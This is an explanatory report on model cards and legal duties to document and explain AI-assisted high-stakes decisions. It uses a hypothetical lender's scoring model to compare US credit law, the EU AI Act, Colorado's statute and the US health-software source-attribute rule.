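# Model cards and duties to explain high-stakes AI decisions

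## High-stakes decisions and the case for documenting and explaining them

High-stakes decisions determine a person's access to work, credit, housing, education, insurance, health care or public benefits. Some statutes use the term "consequential decisions" to mean much the same. Lenders, employers, landlords, insurers, hospitals and benefits agencies use AI models to help make these decisions. Legislators have passed or proposed laws that would require whoever builds such a model to document what it is for and how well it works, and whoever uses it to explain a refusal to the person refused. Supporters expect these duties to give the public grounds to trust the decisions. They also expect them to help regulators, who can inspect only some of the systems in use, choose the ones most likely to do harm, an approach called targeted oversight.

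### A lender, its supplier and its applicants

A hypothetical lender makes car loans and mortgages using a scoring model it buys from a software company. When someone applies, the lender enters the applicant's income, existing debts, years in the current job, missed payments and postcode, and the model returns a score between 0 and 100 that estimates how likely the applicant is to repay. The lender approves applications that score 60 or above, has a loan officer review those that score between 50 and 59, and rejects those below 50.

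The software company is the developer, or "provider" in EU law. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system on people. The applicant did not choose the model or the cut-off, and may not know that the lender used a model. A refusal, a smaller loan or a materially worse interest rate is an adverse outcome for the applicant. US regulators include the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the federal rules on discrimination in credit, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the equivalent law against employers.

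The developer, the lender, the applicant and the regulator each see only part of the system. The developer knows what data went into the model and how it performed in tests, but doesn't know this lender's applicants and did not choose the cut-off of 60. The lender knows its applicants and its cut-off but may know very little about the model. The applicant sees only their own form and the lender's answer. A regulator can demand most of the remaining information, but only from the lenders it has time to examine.

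### Documents, explanations and audits

A model card is a short document that describes a model's intended uses, test results by group, data and limits. Every reader gets the same one. Developers also keep fuller technical documentation for regulators, which they do not normally publish. An explanation is for one person and covers one decision. For instance, a lender might write to tell an applicant that her debts were high for her income and that she had missed two payments.

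In an outcome audit, the auditor counts what happened to everyone who applied, group by group, instead of relying on model cards or letters to applicants. A lender could send thousands of letters, each truthful about debts and missed payments, while approving 60% of one group and 42% of another. That gap appears only when someone compares the decisions. A model card with results by group comes closer to showing it, but those results come from the developer's test data, and this lender's applicants may be quite different.

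### Treatment, impact and proxies

The law allows some unequal results. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) sets out the grounds on which the Act bars US lenders from discriminating against applicants: race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, living on public assistance, and having used their rights under consumer credit law. People who share one of these traits form a protected group.

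The lender would be engaging in disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait, if it took five points off every woman's score. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever anyone intended. The idea entered US law through the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Duke Power required a high-school education or a passing mark on a general intelligence test. Both requirements had little to do with doing the job well and disproportionately excluded black applicants. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the requirements.

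In employment law, a worker challenging a disparity must first show that a particular practice causes it. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective, less harmful practice that the employer refuses to adopt.

Proxies blur the line between disparate treatment and disparate impact. A proxy is an input that carries information about a protected trait without naming it. In a racially segregated city, postcode predicts race fairly well, even if the race column is deleted from the data. According to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, neutral criteria that a lender adopts as proxies still count as intentional discrimination in credit. But "adopts" suggests that someone chose the criteria for that purpose. A model trained on past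 loans may give weight to postcode simply because it helps predict repayment, and if nobody at the developer or the lender thought about race, the case looks much more like disparate impact.

The US federal government is abandoning disparate impact. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the CFPB removed the "effects test", the credit version of the doctrine, from its regulation in April 2026, with effect from 21 July. The Bureau argues that the credit statute lacks the wording about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other laws, and that the test rested on committee reports from the 1970s. The Court has never ruled on the point. The change does not affect the Fair Housing Act or state laws. So if the lender's model produces the same racial gap in mortgages and car loans, the mortgage applicants have a federal disparate-impact claim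 but, on the Bureau's reading, the car-loan applicants do not. Consumer Finance Monitor reported that the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued to overturn the rule on 27 May. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, are businesses that test lending models for discrimination.

In employment, disparate-impact liability faces a constitutional challenge. In June 2026 the Justice Department published the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion for the EEOC on the employment title of the Civil Rights Act. Its lawyers argue that liability for effects alone pushes employers to make decisions based on race to avoid lawsuits. They cite New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam on which white candidates had done better, to avoid being sued. The Supreme Court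 held that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination. The lawyers say a disparity should count only when it points strongly to intent, and ordinary tests and background checks should count as job-related unless they are plainly arbitrary.

The objection is stronger when an employer responds to a gap by adjusting results by race than when it drops a useless requirement like the ones in *Griggs*. Either way, the dispute affects which evidence matters most. If liability depends on effects, a plaintiff most needs outcome data, but the more it depends on intent, the more the plaintiff needs records of why the developer chose an input and which alternatives it rejected.

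### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The usual measure of a gap is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = (group's rate of favourable decisions) ÷ (rate for the most favoured group)

Suppose the lender approves 600 of 1,000 white applicants and 210 of 500 black applicants. The approval rates are 60% and 42%, and the impact ratio for black applicants is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70.

In hiring, US agencies have long compared that ratio with 0.80, a threshold from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the section reprinted as the EEOC's *Information on impact* (2010), enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not treat a higher one that way. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing requirements might apply to hiring tools that use AI.

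The four-fifths threshold is a rule of thumb for enforcement and gives no safe harbour. A smaller gap can still count if it is significant both statistically and in practice, or if the employer's conduct discouraged people in one group from applying. If two groups of 10,000 applicants have approval rates of 60% and 51%, the ratio is 0.85, which passes, but chance would almost never produce a nine-point gap in groups that large. In small samples, chance alone can produce a failing ratio. If a branch approves 12 of 20 applicants from one group and 2 of 5 from another, the ratio is 0.67, which fails, but one more approval in the second group would raise it to 1.

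The ratio also depends on which outcome one counts. With approval rates of 98% and 92%, the impact ratio is a comfortable 0.94, but the refusal rates are 2% and 8%, so one group is refused four times as often. Under the Guidelines, the agencies look first at the whole selection process and usually leave its separate parts alone if it shows no adverse impact overall. A gap produced by a screening model could therefore go unchallenged if later interviews happen to cancel it.

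The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the Guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Rescission would leave in place the disparate-impact provisions that Congress wrote into the statute in 1991, and workers and states could still sue. Employers would lose the agency's official method for showing that a test is valid.

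### Where the two duties came from

The model card began as a voluntary proposal from machine-learning researchers. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) noted that people had found systematic errors in commercial models only after companies put them to use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, discovered that face recognition software failed to detect her own face, and later worked with others to document its higher error rates for darker-skinned women. The paper proposed that each released model come with a record of one or two pages, similar to the datasheets that electronics makers supply with components. The record would include results for combinations of groups as well as for single ones. The paper gave the example of a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, which had hired white women as secretaries and black men for the factory floor, but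 black women for neither. The judges missed this because they considered women and black workers separately. The paper's two sample cards covered a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments. Neither model makes decisions like approving a loan, but the intended readers already included policymakers and affected people seeking a remedy.

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop discrimination by sex and marital status. In 1976 it added race, religion, age and other grounds, and gave refused applicants a right to learn the reasons. The Senate committee behind the bill expected that lenders who had to explain their decisions would be less inclined to discriminate, and that applicants would learn where their credit fell short. The CFPB acknowledges that the committee's report also left courts and agencies free to consider the effects of a lender's practices. The 2026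 rule removes the federal check on effects but keeps the duty to give reasons, which leaves explanations with a larger role in preventing discrimination than the drafters gave them.

### Four premises behind a mandate

*The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency*, by Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues including Margaret Mitchell, makes the argument for compulsory documentation. It argues that documentation clarifies who is responsible for what, helps people seek redress, encourages developers to test for discrimination, and supports "appropriate levels of trust". It also calls documentation "necessary but not sufficient for accountability". For this reasoning to apply to outside readers, four things must be true, and different evidence is relevant to each.

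1. **The record is accurate.** The developer's test results are true and cover the groups that matter, and the lender's letter names the factors that really lowered the score. Studies of published documents show what developers leave out. Technical work on explanation methods shows when a stated reason can differ from the real one, and outcome audits can catch a document that is simply wrong.

2. **Someone able to judge it reads it.** This might be the lender's purchasing team, a loan officer or a bank examiner. IAPP's *5 things to know about AI model cards*, from an association of privacy professionals, is doubtful about ordinary readers: cards are supposed to serve everyone but in practice suit developers and researchers. Experiments can test this directly, by giving people a document or an explanation and counting the errors they catch.

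3. **That reader can act on it.** An applicant may understand her letter perfectly and have no appeal. A lender may dislike what it reads and be tied to the supplier for three more years. Legal texts show who holds which powers, and the record of regulators and courts shows whether they use them.

4. **The action changes outcomes or justifies trust.** For outcomes the best evidence is an audit before and after. Surveys and experiments can show whether people trust a decision more once they have an explanation, but not whether they should. An applicant reassured by a courteous and truthful letter from the lender with the 0.70 ratio has learned nothing about the ratio.

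The four premises depend on each other, so moderate doubts about each add up to a larger doubt about whether they all hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold would be about 41%. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of how any real mandate performs.

Documentation can also improve a model before any outsider reads it. Chmielinski and colleagues think that writing documentation makes developers reflect on their choices. A developer who must fill in a table of results by group may test the model on each group for the first time, and might then fix it before any lender buys it. But IAPP warns that cards could become a way to "check the box", with training data described as "publicly available" and little more.

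## What model documentation must contain

How much a document reveals about discrimination depends on how precisely its fields are defined and who can read it. A developer can fill a field labeled "training data" with two words, for example. The voluntary 2018 model card sets a stricter standard for reporting results by group than most later laws do.

### The nine parts of a model card

Mitchell and colleagues divide the card into nine parts. The first, *model details*, covers who built the model, when, its type, version and licence, and where to send questions. The version number matters because a buyer who reads the card for one version and installs another could be badly misinformed. In their sample card for a detector of toxic comments, the earlier version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the later one performed much more evenly.

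The *Intended use* section of a model card lists the purposes and users the developer had in mind, along with uses to avoid, which are modeled on the warning labels on food and toys. For example, the developer of a lender's scoring model might write that it ranks applicants for car loans and mortgages and should not be used to screen tenants.

*Factors* are whatever might change how well the model works, such as the group a person belongs to, the instrument that collected the input, or the conditions of use. For a credit model, the instrument could be the credit bureau that supplied the applicant's file. Developers are supposed to list the factors they think relevant, list the ones they tested, and explain any difference between the two lists. The sample card for a smile detector lists skin type as a relevant factor but gives results only by age and gender, because the photographs had no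 labels for skin type. A credit model's developer could easily lack labels for race, since US credit rules generally bar lenders from asking about race on a car-loan application.

Under *metrics*, the developer explains which performance measures it chose and why, what cut-off it used, and how it estimated uncertainty. Mitchell and colleagues want the *evaluation data* to be open to outsiders and to include people who may be difficult for the model to handle as well as typical ones. For *training data*, which may be confidential, they would accept just basic facts about how many people from each group it includes. In their own card for the toxicity detector, they describe the training data as proprietary and give only a little information about its sources.

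*Quantitative analyses* give the results for each factor separately and for combinations of factors. On the smile detector's card, one of these tables showed that the model's "smiling" classifications were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. *Ethical considerations* cover sensitive data, possible harms and what the developer did about them. *Caveats and recommendations* cover any remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the test data.

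Datasheets and system cards are related to model cards but differ in scope. A datasheet describes a dataset, including why it was collected, who is in it, and how people selected and labelled the records. It could show that few of the loans in the training data went to one group, but not how the finished model treats that group. A system card covers the whole product around one or more models, including its filters, settings and human checks. The makers of large chatbots often publish one with a new release. In the lender's case, the model card covers the score but not what happens after it. A system card would also describe the cut-off of 60 and the loan officer who reviews scores from 50 to 59, so the developer would need the lender's help to write it.

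### A card for the lender's model

Suppose the developer tests the scoring model on 10,000 applicants from two groups, A and B, and counts every score below 60 as a refusal.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Would repay, approved | 5,700 | 960 | 6,660 |
| Would repay, refused | 300 | 240 | 540 |
| Would not repay, approved | 200 | 60 | 260 |
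| Would not repay, refused | 1,800 | 740 | 2,540 |
| Accuracy | 93.75% | 85% | 92% |
| Share of creditworthy applicants refused | 5% | 20% | 7.5% |
| Approval rate | 73.75% | 51% | 69.2% |

A creditworthy applicant in group B is four times as likely to get a refusal as one in group A. The impact ratio is 0.51 ÷ 0.7375 = 0.69. The developer could nevertheless fill a card with sentences like these, all of them true:

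- The model makes the right decision for 92% of applicants.
- Of the applicants it approves, 96% repay.
- It wrongly refuses only 7.5% of creditworthy applicants.
- Its accuracy is at least 85% in both groups.
- Race is not among its inputs.

The first three are averages, and group A dominates them because it supplies 80% of the applicants. The sentence about inputs can be true no matter how much harm the model does through proxies. The sentence about accuracy in both groups is the most instructive, because the developer has broken down the results by group and the reader still can't see the problem. Accuracy counts correct refusals as successes. In group B, 800 of the 2,000 applicants would not repay, and the model correctly refuses 740 of them. This raises the group's accuracy even though the model also refuses 240 creditworthy people.

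The card's quantitative analyses would reveal the gap if they reported the share of creditworthy applicants refused in each group, known as the false negative rate. Mitchell and colleagues point out that equal false negative rates across groups satisfy one common definition of fairness, equality of opportunity. They recommend listing all the main error rates and explaining which ones the developer prioritized. A developer who followed that advice would have to report both groups' false negative rates, 5% and 20%.

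The impact ratio would also signal a problem, but it combines the model's mistakes with the difference in repayment rates between the groups. In group A 75% of applicants would repay, and in group B 60%. A model that never made a mistake would approve exactly those shares, for an impact ratio of 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.80. If the real model refused creditworthy applicants in group B at group A's rate of 5%, it would approve 1,200 of the 2,000, and the ratio would be 0.81. That is just above the four-fifths threshold, so the whole shortfall below the threshold comes from the model's extra mistakes about group B, which a reader could not determine from the ratio alone.

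Small groups make the table less reliable. With 1,200 creditworthy people in group B, the margin of error on the 20% refusal rate is about two percentage points. If only 60 creditworthy people shared some combination of traits and 12 of them were refused, the rate would again be 20%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 10% to 30%. This is why Mitchell and colleagues ask for confidence intervals next to the results.

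The table is harder to complete for credit, because the developer would need to know which refused applicants would have repaid, and nobody can observe repayment of a loan that was never made. Historical data contain repayment records only for people whom some earlier lender approved. The developer can test the model on those people alone or estimate how the others would have behaved. Either way, the most important row in the table, the creditworthy people refused, rests partly on assumptions, and a card should state them.

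The figures also apply to only one cut-off. A lender that raised it from 60 to 70 would refuse more people in both groups, but not necessarily in the same proportion. Mitchell and colleagues suggest adding a slider to digital cards that recalculates the results at different cut-offs. On paper, the developer could print the table for several cut-offs.

### The EU's three documents

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the developer of a high-risk system to produce three documents, each for a different kind of reader. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, including hiring, admission to schools and universities, credit scoring, the pricing of life and health insurance, and eligibility for public benefits.

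Article 11 covers the technical documentation. The developer must write it before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date, and small companies may use a simplified form. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, which go well beyond a model card. The developer must describe:

- the system's general logic, what it optimises for, and the reasons for the main design choices;
- where the training data came from, and how people selected, labelled and cleaned them;
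- the tests, with dated and signed reports;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- the foreseeable risks, including risks of discrimination, and how the developer manages them;
- the plan for monitoring the system after sale.

Two requirements in Annex IV are relevant to the lender's gap. The file must give the system's accuracy for the "specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the developer intends it to be used, and the metrics used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts". On a narrow reading, the developer could meet the accuracy requirement by reporting the 94% and 85%. The requirement on discriminatory impacts should lead the developer to report the 5% and 20% as well, but the Act lets the developer choose the metrics. The developer must explain why they are appropriate.

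The developer must keep this file available to the authorities for ten years, but does not have to publish it or show it to the lender. For credit, hiring and benefits systems, the developer assesses its own compliance before sale. People outside the company might therefore never see the file unless a regulator asks for it.

Under Article 13, the lender gets the instructions for use. These must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, maintenance, the circumstances that could create risks, and the human oversight it needs. Where applicable, they must also help the lender interpret the system's output. They must include performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". Results by group seem appropriate for any credit model, but a developer with poor results for some groups might still find a reason to omit them, perhaps that its test data had no reliable labels for ethnicity, and the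 lender would have little basis for objecting.

The third document is an entry in a public EU database. Before selling the system, the developer must register its own name, the system's purpose, a short description of its inputs and logic, and the countries where it is available. The entry includes the instructions for use, except for systems in policing, migration and border control. An applicant or a journalist could therefore read what the developer told the lender, including any results by group. Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems, but private lenders don't have to, so someone could find the scoring model in the database without learning which lenders had bought it.

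These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment adopted that year moved most of the Annex III duties to 2 December 2027. The European Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards that developers would use to comply were not ready. The Act also exempts most systems already on the market when the duties begin, until the developer significantly changes the design. A private lender that installed its scoring model in November 2027 might use it for years without the developer having to write the technical documentation.

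### Colorado's duties for developers

Colorado's legislature took a lighter approach. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and government services. A score counts if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, so the lender's model is clearly within the law. From 1 January 2027, section 6-1-1702 requires the developer to give each deployer:

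- a general statement of the intended uses and of known harmful or inappropriate uses;
- the categories of data used in training, to the extent known;
- known limitations, including known risks and circumstances in which nobody should use the system;
- instructions for use, monitoring and human review;
- the information the deployer needs for its own notices to individuals.

The developer must also notify deployers of material updates within a reasonable time and keep records for at least three years. The section does not require the developer to publish the documentation or to include test results, either overall or by group.

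If the developer has made the table, there is a good argument that it must disclose the 20% to the lender as a "known limitation." A developer that never tested by group has no known limitation to disclose, so this wording leaves it better off than one that checks. The same law sets a stricter standard for updates, which count as material if the developer "knows or reasonably should know" that they are likely to affect performance. Applying that standard to limitations would have made it much riskier to skip the test.

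The section does not cover some models. A company that builds a model only for its own use is not a "developer" under the law. If the lender built its own scoring model, it would still have to give applicants notices, but nobody would have to write the documentation. The duty also applies only where the developer marketed, configured, sold or licensed the system for this kind of decision. If a loan officer pasted applications into a general-purpose chatbot, against its terms of use, the chatbot's maker would not have to supply a list of limitations for lending.

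The Colorado Department of Law has tried to make the section more concrete in Rule 5 of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, a draft of August 2026. The rule would require disclosures that give deployers a "meaningful understanding and accurate expectations" of known limitations and risks. Developers would have to specify which types of decision the system is and is not for, so "general consumer use" would presumably no longer be specific enough. They would also have to describe the training data in enough detail for a deployer to understand them, and identify any sensitive or biometric data.

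The draft is softer on monitoring, where the developer "should" include, "as appropriate", methods for collecting and analysing aggregate data about the system, and instructions for working out the primary factors behind a particular output. The method for aggregate data could be the most important part of the rule, because a lender that followed it might count its own approvals by group and discover the gap without the developer's table. But the rule does not mention groups, and "as appropriate" gives the developer wide discretion.

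Rule 4 would require a company that builds another firm's model into its own product to make reasonable efforts to obtain the original developer's documentation and pass it on. The draft cites section 6-1-1704 for that documentation, but that section contains the deployer's notices, and the correct reference is evidently 6-1-1702. The rules would take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as the law.

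### Source attributes in US hospital software

A model-card mandate has been in force in US health care for nearly two years, but it is about to end. The federal health department finalised the rule in December 2023 (HHS, 2023) through its Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies the software that holds patient records. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. By the department's count, certified software supported the care given by more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians, so the rule reached most of the sector without a new law on AI.

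Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert or a readmission risk score, has had to include 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these attributes cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its data, its validation and performance, and how the developer will maintain it. Funding is an unusual but useful field. Nonalgorithmic gives the example of WISeR, a Medicare pilot that uses AI to review requests for treatment in six states. Its suppliers earn part of their pay from the savings from denied requests, which anyone relying on their recommendations would want to know.

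*Source attributes*, documentation from the software supplier Health Samurai, lists race, ethnicity, language, sex, sexual orientation and gender identity among the variables the form covers. The fairness attributes require the developer to describe how it tries to make the output fair, how it reduces bias, and where anyone has assessed the tool's validity and fairness outside the original data. The regulation also calls for quantitative measures of fairness on test data but does not prescribe a measure or a set of groups, so the developer of a sepsis alert could give one summary figure instead of the alert's error rate for each racial group. A developer that has no results on outside data may mark them as unavailable.

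Patients do not see any of this, and developers had to make only their risk management practices public. Healthcare Dive reported in 2023 that developers should make the information available to "a limited set of identified users". The government's certification guide, *Decision support interventions* (2024), uses the same phrase for the people who may configure the tools, who are chosen by role. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health information technology association, adds that these users must be able to write and revise source attributes. They must also be able to export feedback that records what the tool recommended and what the clinician did. In effect, the hospital can keep adding to the card after it buys the tool, which neither the EU nor Colorado provides for.

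Within a year of the requirement taking effect, the government proposed to drop it. The proposal, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, was published on 29 December 2025 and open for comment until 27 February 2026. It would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and cut down seven others, including the one containing the source attributes. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, a law firm's summary, reports that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

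ONC's final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removes 14 certification criteria instead of the 34 originally planned (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). It still removes the model card requirements. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists the deletions as the display of source attributes, the duty to manage a predictive tool's risks, and the duty to keep both under review. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for three amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*). As of early December 2026, the source attributes therefore remain compulsory for about three more weeks.

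ONC argued mainly that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients. It also said that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The $1.55 billion that the government expects to save comes from the whole package, not just the model cards.

According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and some argued that ONC had considered the wrong readers. A doctor on a night shift has no time to study how a developer validated a sepsis alert, but the hospital committee that decides whether to buy the alert does, and it can refuse the purchase. ONC's observation about clinicians is plausible, but it doesn't show whether such committees used the attributes. The Food and Drug Administration doesn't review many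 of the tools, so the rule against discrimination is the only federal check on them.

Hospitals can still write the 31 attributes into their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic advises. A large hospital group may get these terms, but a small clinic that buys a standard package will probably have to accept whatever documentation comes with it.

### The regimes compared

| Document | Main fields | Who writes it | Who may see it | Results by group |
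|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card, as Mitchell and colleagues propose it | Nine parts, from model details to caveats | Developer, voluntarily | Public, if the developer releases it | Recommended, including combinations of groups |
| EU technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Design, data, tests, risks, oversight, monitoring | Developer | Regulator | Required for accuracy; developer chooses the metric for discriminatory impacts |
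| EU instructions for use (Article 13) | Purpose, accuracy, risks, human oversight | Developer | Deployer, and mostly the public through the database | "When appropriate" |
| EU database entry | Names, purpose, short description of inputs and logic | Developer; public authorities register their own use | Mostly public | Not required in the entry itself |
| Colorado, section 6-1-1702 | Uses, categories of training data, known limitations, instructions | Developer | Deployer | Not required |
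| Colorado, draft Rule 5 | Types of decision, detail on data, monitoring methods, primary factors | Developer | Deployer | Not required |
| US source attributes, until 28 December 2026 | 31 attributes, including funding, validation and fairness | Developer of certified software | Selected users at the deployer | Fairness measure required; developer chooses measure and groups |

Of the laws, only the EU's clearly requires performance figures for separate groups, and these go in technical documentation that neither the lender nor its applicants have a right to read. None of the laws specifically requires developers to report the share of qualified people in each group whom the model turns down. A developer could therefore comply truthfully with any of them and leave out the one comparison that shows what is wrong with the lender's model.

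### Trade secrets

Developers often object that documentation would reveal their methods to competitors. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" partly accommodates this concern. It does not require companies to disclose proprietary training techniques, and it lets them give only a basic summary of confidential training data. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they doubted that any standard format could prevent misleading results, at least in the near term. They therefore saw the card as one tool to use alongside others, such as outside audits and adversarial testing.

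The EU Act handles secrecy mainly by restricting who can read sensitive material. The developer must include its design choices and test reports in the technical documentation, even if they are commercially valuable, and the authorities who read the documentation must protect trade secrets and source code. Regulators can therefore see far more than competitors can, but the restriction also excludes researchers and applicants who might notice something the regulator missed.

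The Colorado General Assembly requires developers to supply their documentation in a form that protects trade secrets, which can limit what it contains. It applies the same limit to human review. The person who reconsiders a refusal must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the score, but has no right to the source code or the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its output).

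The Colorado Department of Law's draft rules would make the exception harder to abuse. Rule 5 would let a developer withhold required information only if it is a trade secret or another law protects it, and the developer would have to name its legal authority. It would still have to satisfy the section without revealing the secret. For instance, the scoring company could keep its formula secret but would have to warn the lender about a known weakness with short credit histories.

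A table of error rates gives a competitor little help in copying a model, because it shows how the model affects people rather than how it calculates a score. A developer could still try to claim the table as confidential business information, but in Colorado it may not need to. Under the draft rule, a developer must justify withholding information only if section 6-1-1702 requires that information, and the section does not require results by group. The scoring company could leave out the table without calling it a trade secret, and the lender would not be told that anything was missing.

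## What a duty to explain a decision requires

Most model documentation reaches only the lender or the regulator. The loan applicant gets a letter about her own case, and the law determines how much the lender must include in it. US credit law has required lenders to give reasons since the 1970s. EU law lets people ask for an explanation, and similar rules take effect in Colorado and California on 1 January 2027.

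### Principal reasons in US credit law

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal reasons for the refusal. Regulation B expressly rules out answering that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score.

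Suppose an applicant asks the lender for $18,000 to buy a car. The model gives her a score of 44, and the lender refuses her automatically. This letter would fail:

> Thank you for applying for a car loan. We cannot approve your application because it did not meet our lending criteria. Your score was below the minimum our system requires.

Every word is true, but the letter consists of the two forbidden answers. This one would satisfy the duty to give reasons:

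> We have refused your application for a car loan of $18,000. The principal reasons are that your existing debts are too high for your income and that you missed two loan payments in the past year.

The full notice would also include a short statement of the Act's ban on discrimination and the name of the federal agency that supervises the lender. If the lender learned of the missed payments from a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the credit bureau and tell the applicant how to get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes.

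The second letter gives more detail than the law requires. The official commentary to Regulation B allows a lender to name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" is as acceptable as "too short a time in your current job". The commentary sets no number of reasons, but suggests that more than four are unlikely to help. Any factor the lender names must be one it really considered or scored, even if the applicant would find its connection with repayment puzzling, as in the commentary's example of the age of a car.

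A scoring model uses every factor for every applicant, so the lender needs some way to pick out the principal ones. The commentary accepts two methods, among others. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. It then names the factors on which she fell furthest short. Suppose, for simplicity, that the lender's model just adds up points:

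| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 12 | 13 | 1 | 14 | 2 |
| Existing debts | 6 | 13 | 7 | 13 | 7 |
| Years in job | 9 | 11 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| Missed payments | 9 | 14 | 5 | 13 | 4 |
| Postcode | 8 | 10 | 2 | 15 | 7 |
| Total | 44 | 61 | 17 | 66 | 22 |

If the lender gives two reasons and compares her with people who only just passed, it will name her debts and her missed payments. If it compares her with all applicants, it will name her debts and her postcode. Both letters are lawful. People who barely pass tend to live in the same low-scoring areas as she does, so a comparison with them makes postcode look unimportant. If postcode is a proxy for race, only one of the two letters gives her any hint of it. (Most modern models don't simply add up points, which raises the further problem of whether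 a computed reason is faithful.)

An applicant who learns from a lender's letter that missed payments counted against her can check whether she really missed them. If the reason was her debts, she can pay them down before applying again. She cannot tell from the letter how the lender treated other applicants.

The CFPB applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In the 2022 circular, it said that a lender may not use a model too opaque for it to give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding its own model is no defence. The 2023 circular covered the Bureau's sample form, a checklist of common reasons. A lender may not choose the closest reason on the list if the real reason is something else. For example, if it cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague.

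The standing of these circulars is now uncertain because the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, and a lender would need to check that list before citing either circular. The duty doesn't depend on them, though. Regulation B itself requires specific reasons, the commentary requires those reasons to describe factors actually scored, and neither makes an exception for complicated models. Without the circulars, a lender with an opaque model would have slightly more room to argue about what counts as accurate.

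The federal duty to give reasons has gaps. If the lender offers the applicant a smaller loan or a higher rate and she accepts, Regulation B does not treat that as a refusal, so it gives her no right to reasons. There is no general federal equivalent for jobs or rented housing. An employer that rejects someone because of a background check must identify the company that supplied the report, but doesn't have to explain what in the report mattered.

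### Two EU rulings on credit scores

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can also demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" if they ask for it, whereas a US lender must contact the applicant without being asked.

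In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered who makes an automated decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to explain her score. It gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, but withheld the factors and weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, since it only supplied information to lenders.

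The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. The judges worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, applicants would have no rights against the agency, which was the party that knew how the score worked.

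The hypothetical lender's refusals of applicants who score below 50 are clearly automated, because no person is involved. It is less clear whether its decisions on scores from 50 to 59 are automated, because a loan officer reviews them. Under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, it matters how often the officers depart from the score. If an officer follows it 98% of the time, Article 22 probably applies despite the review.

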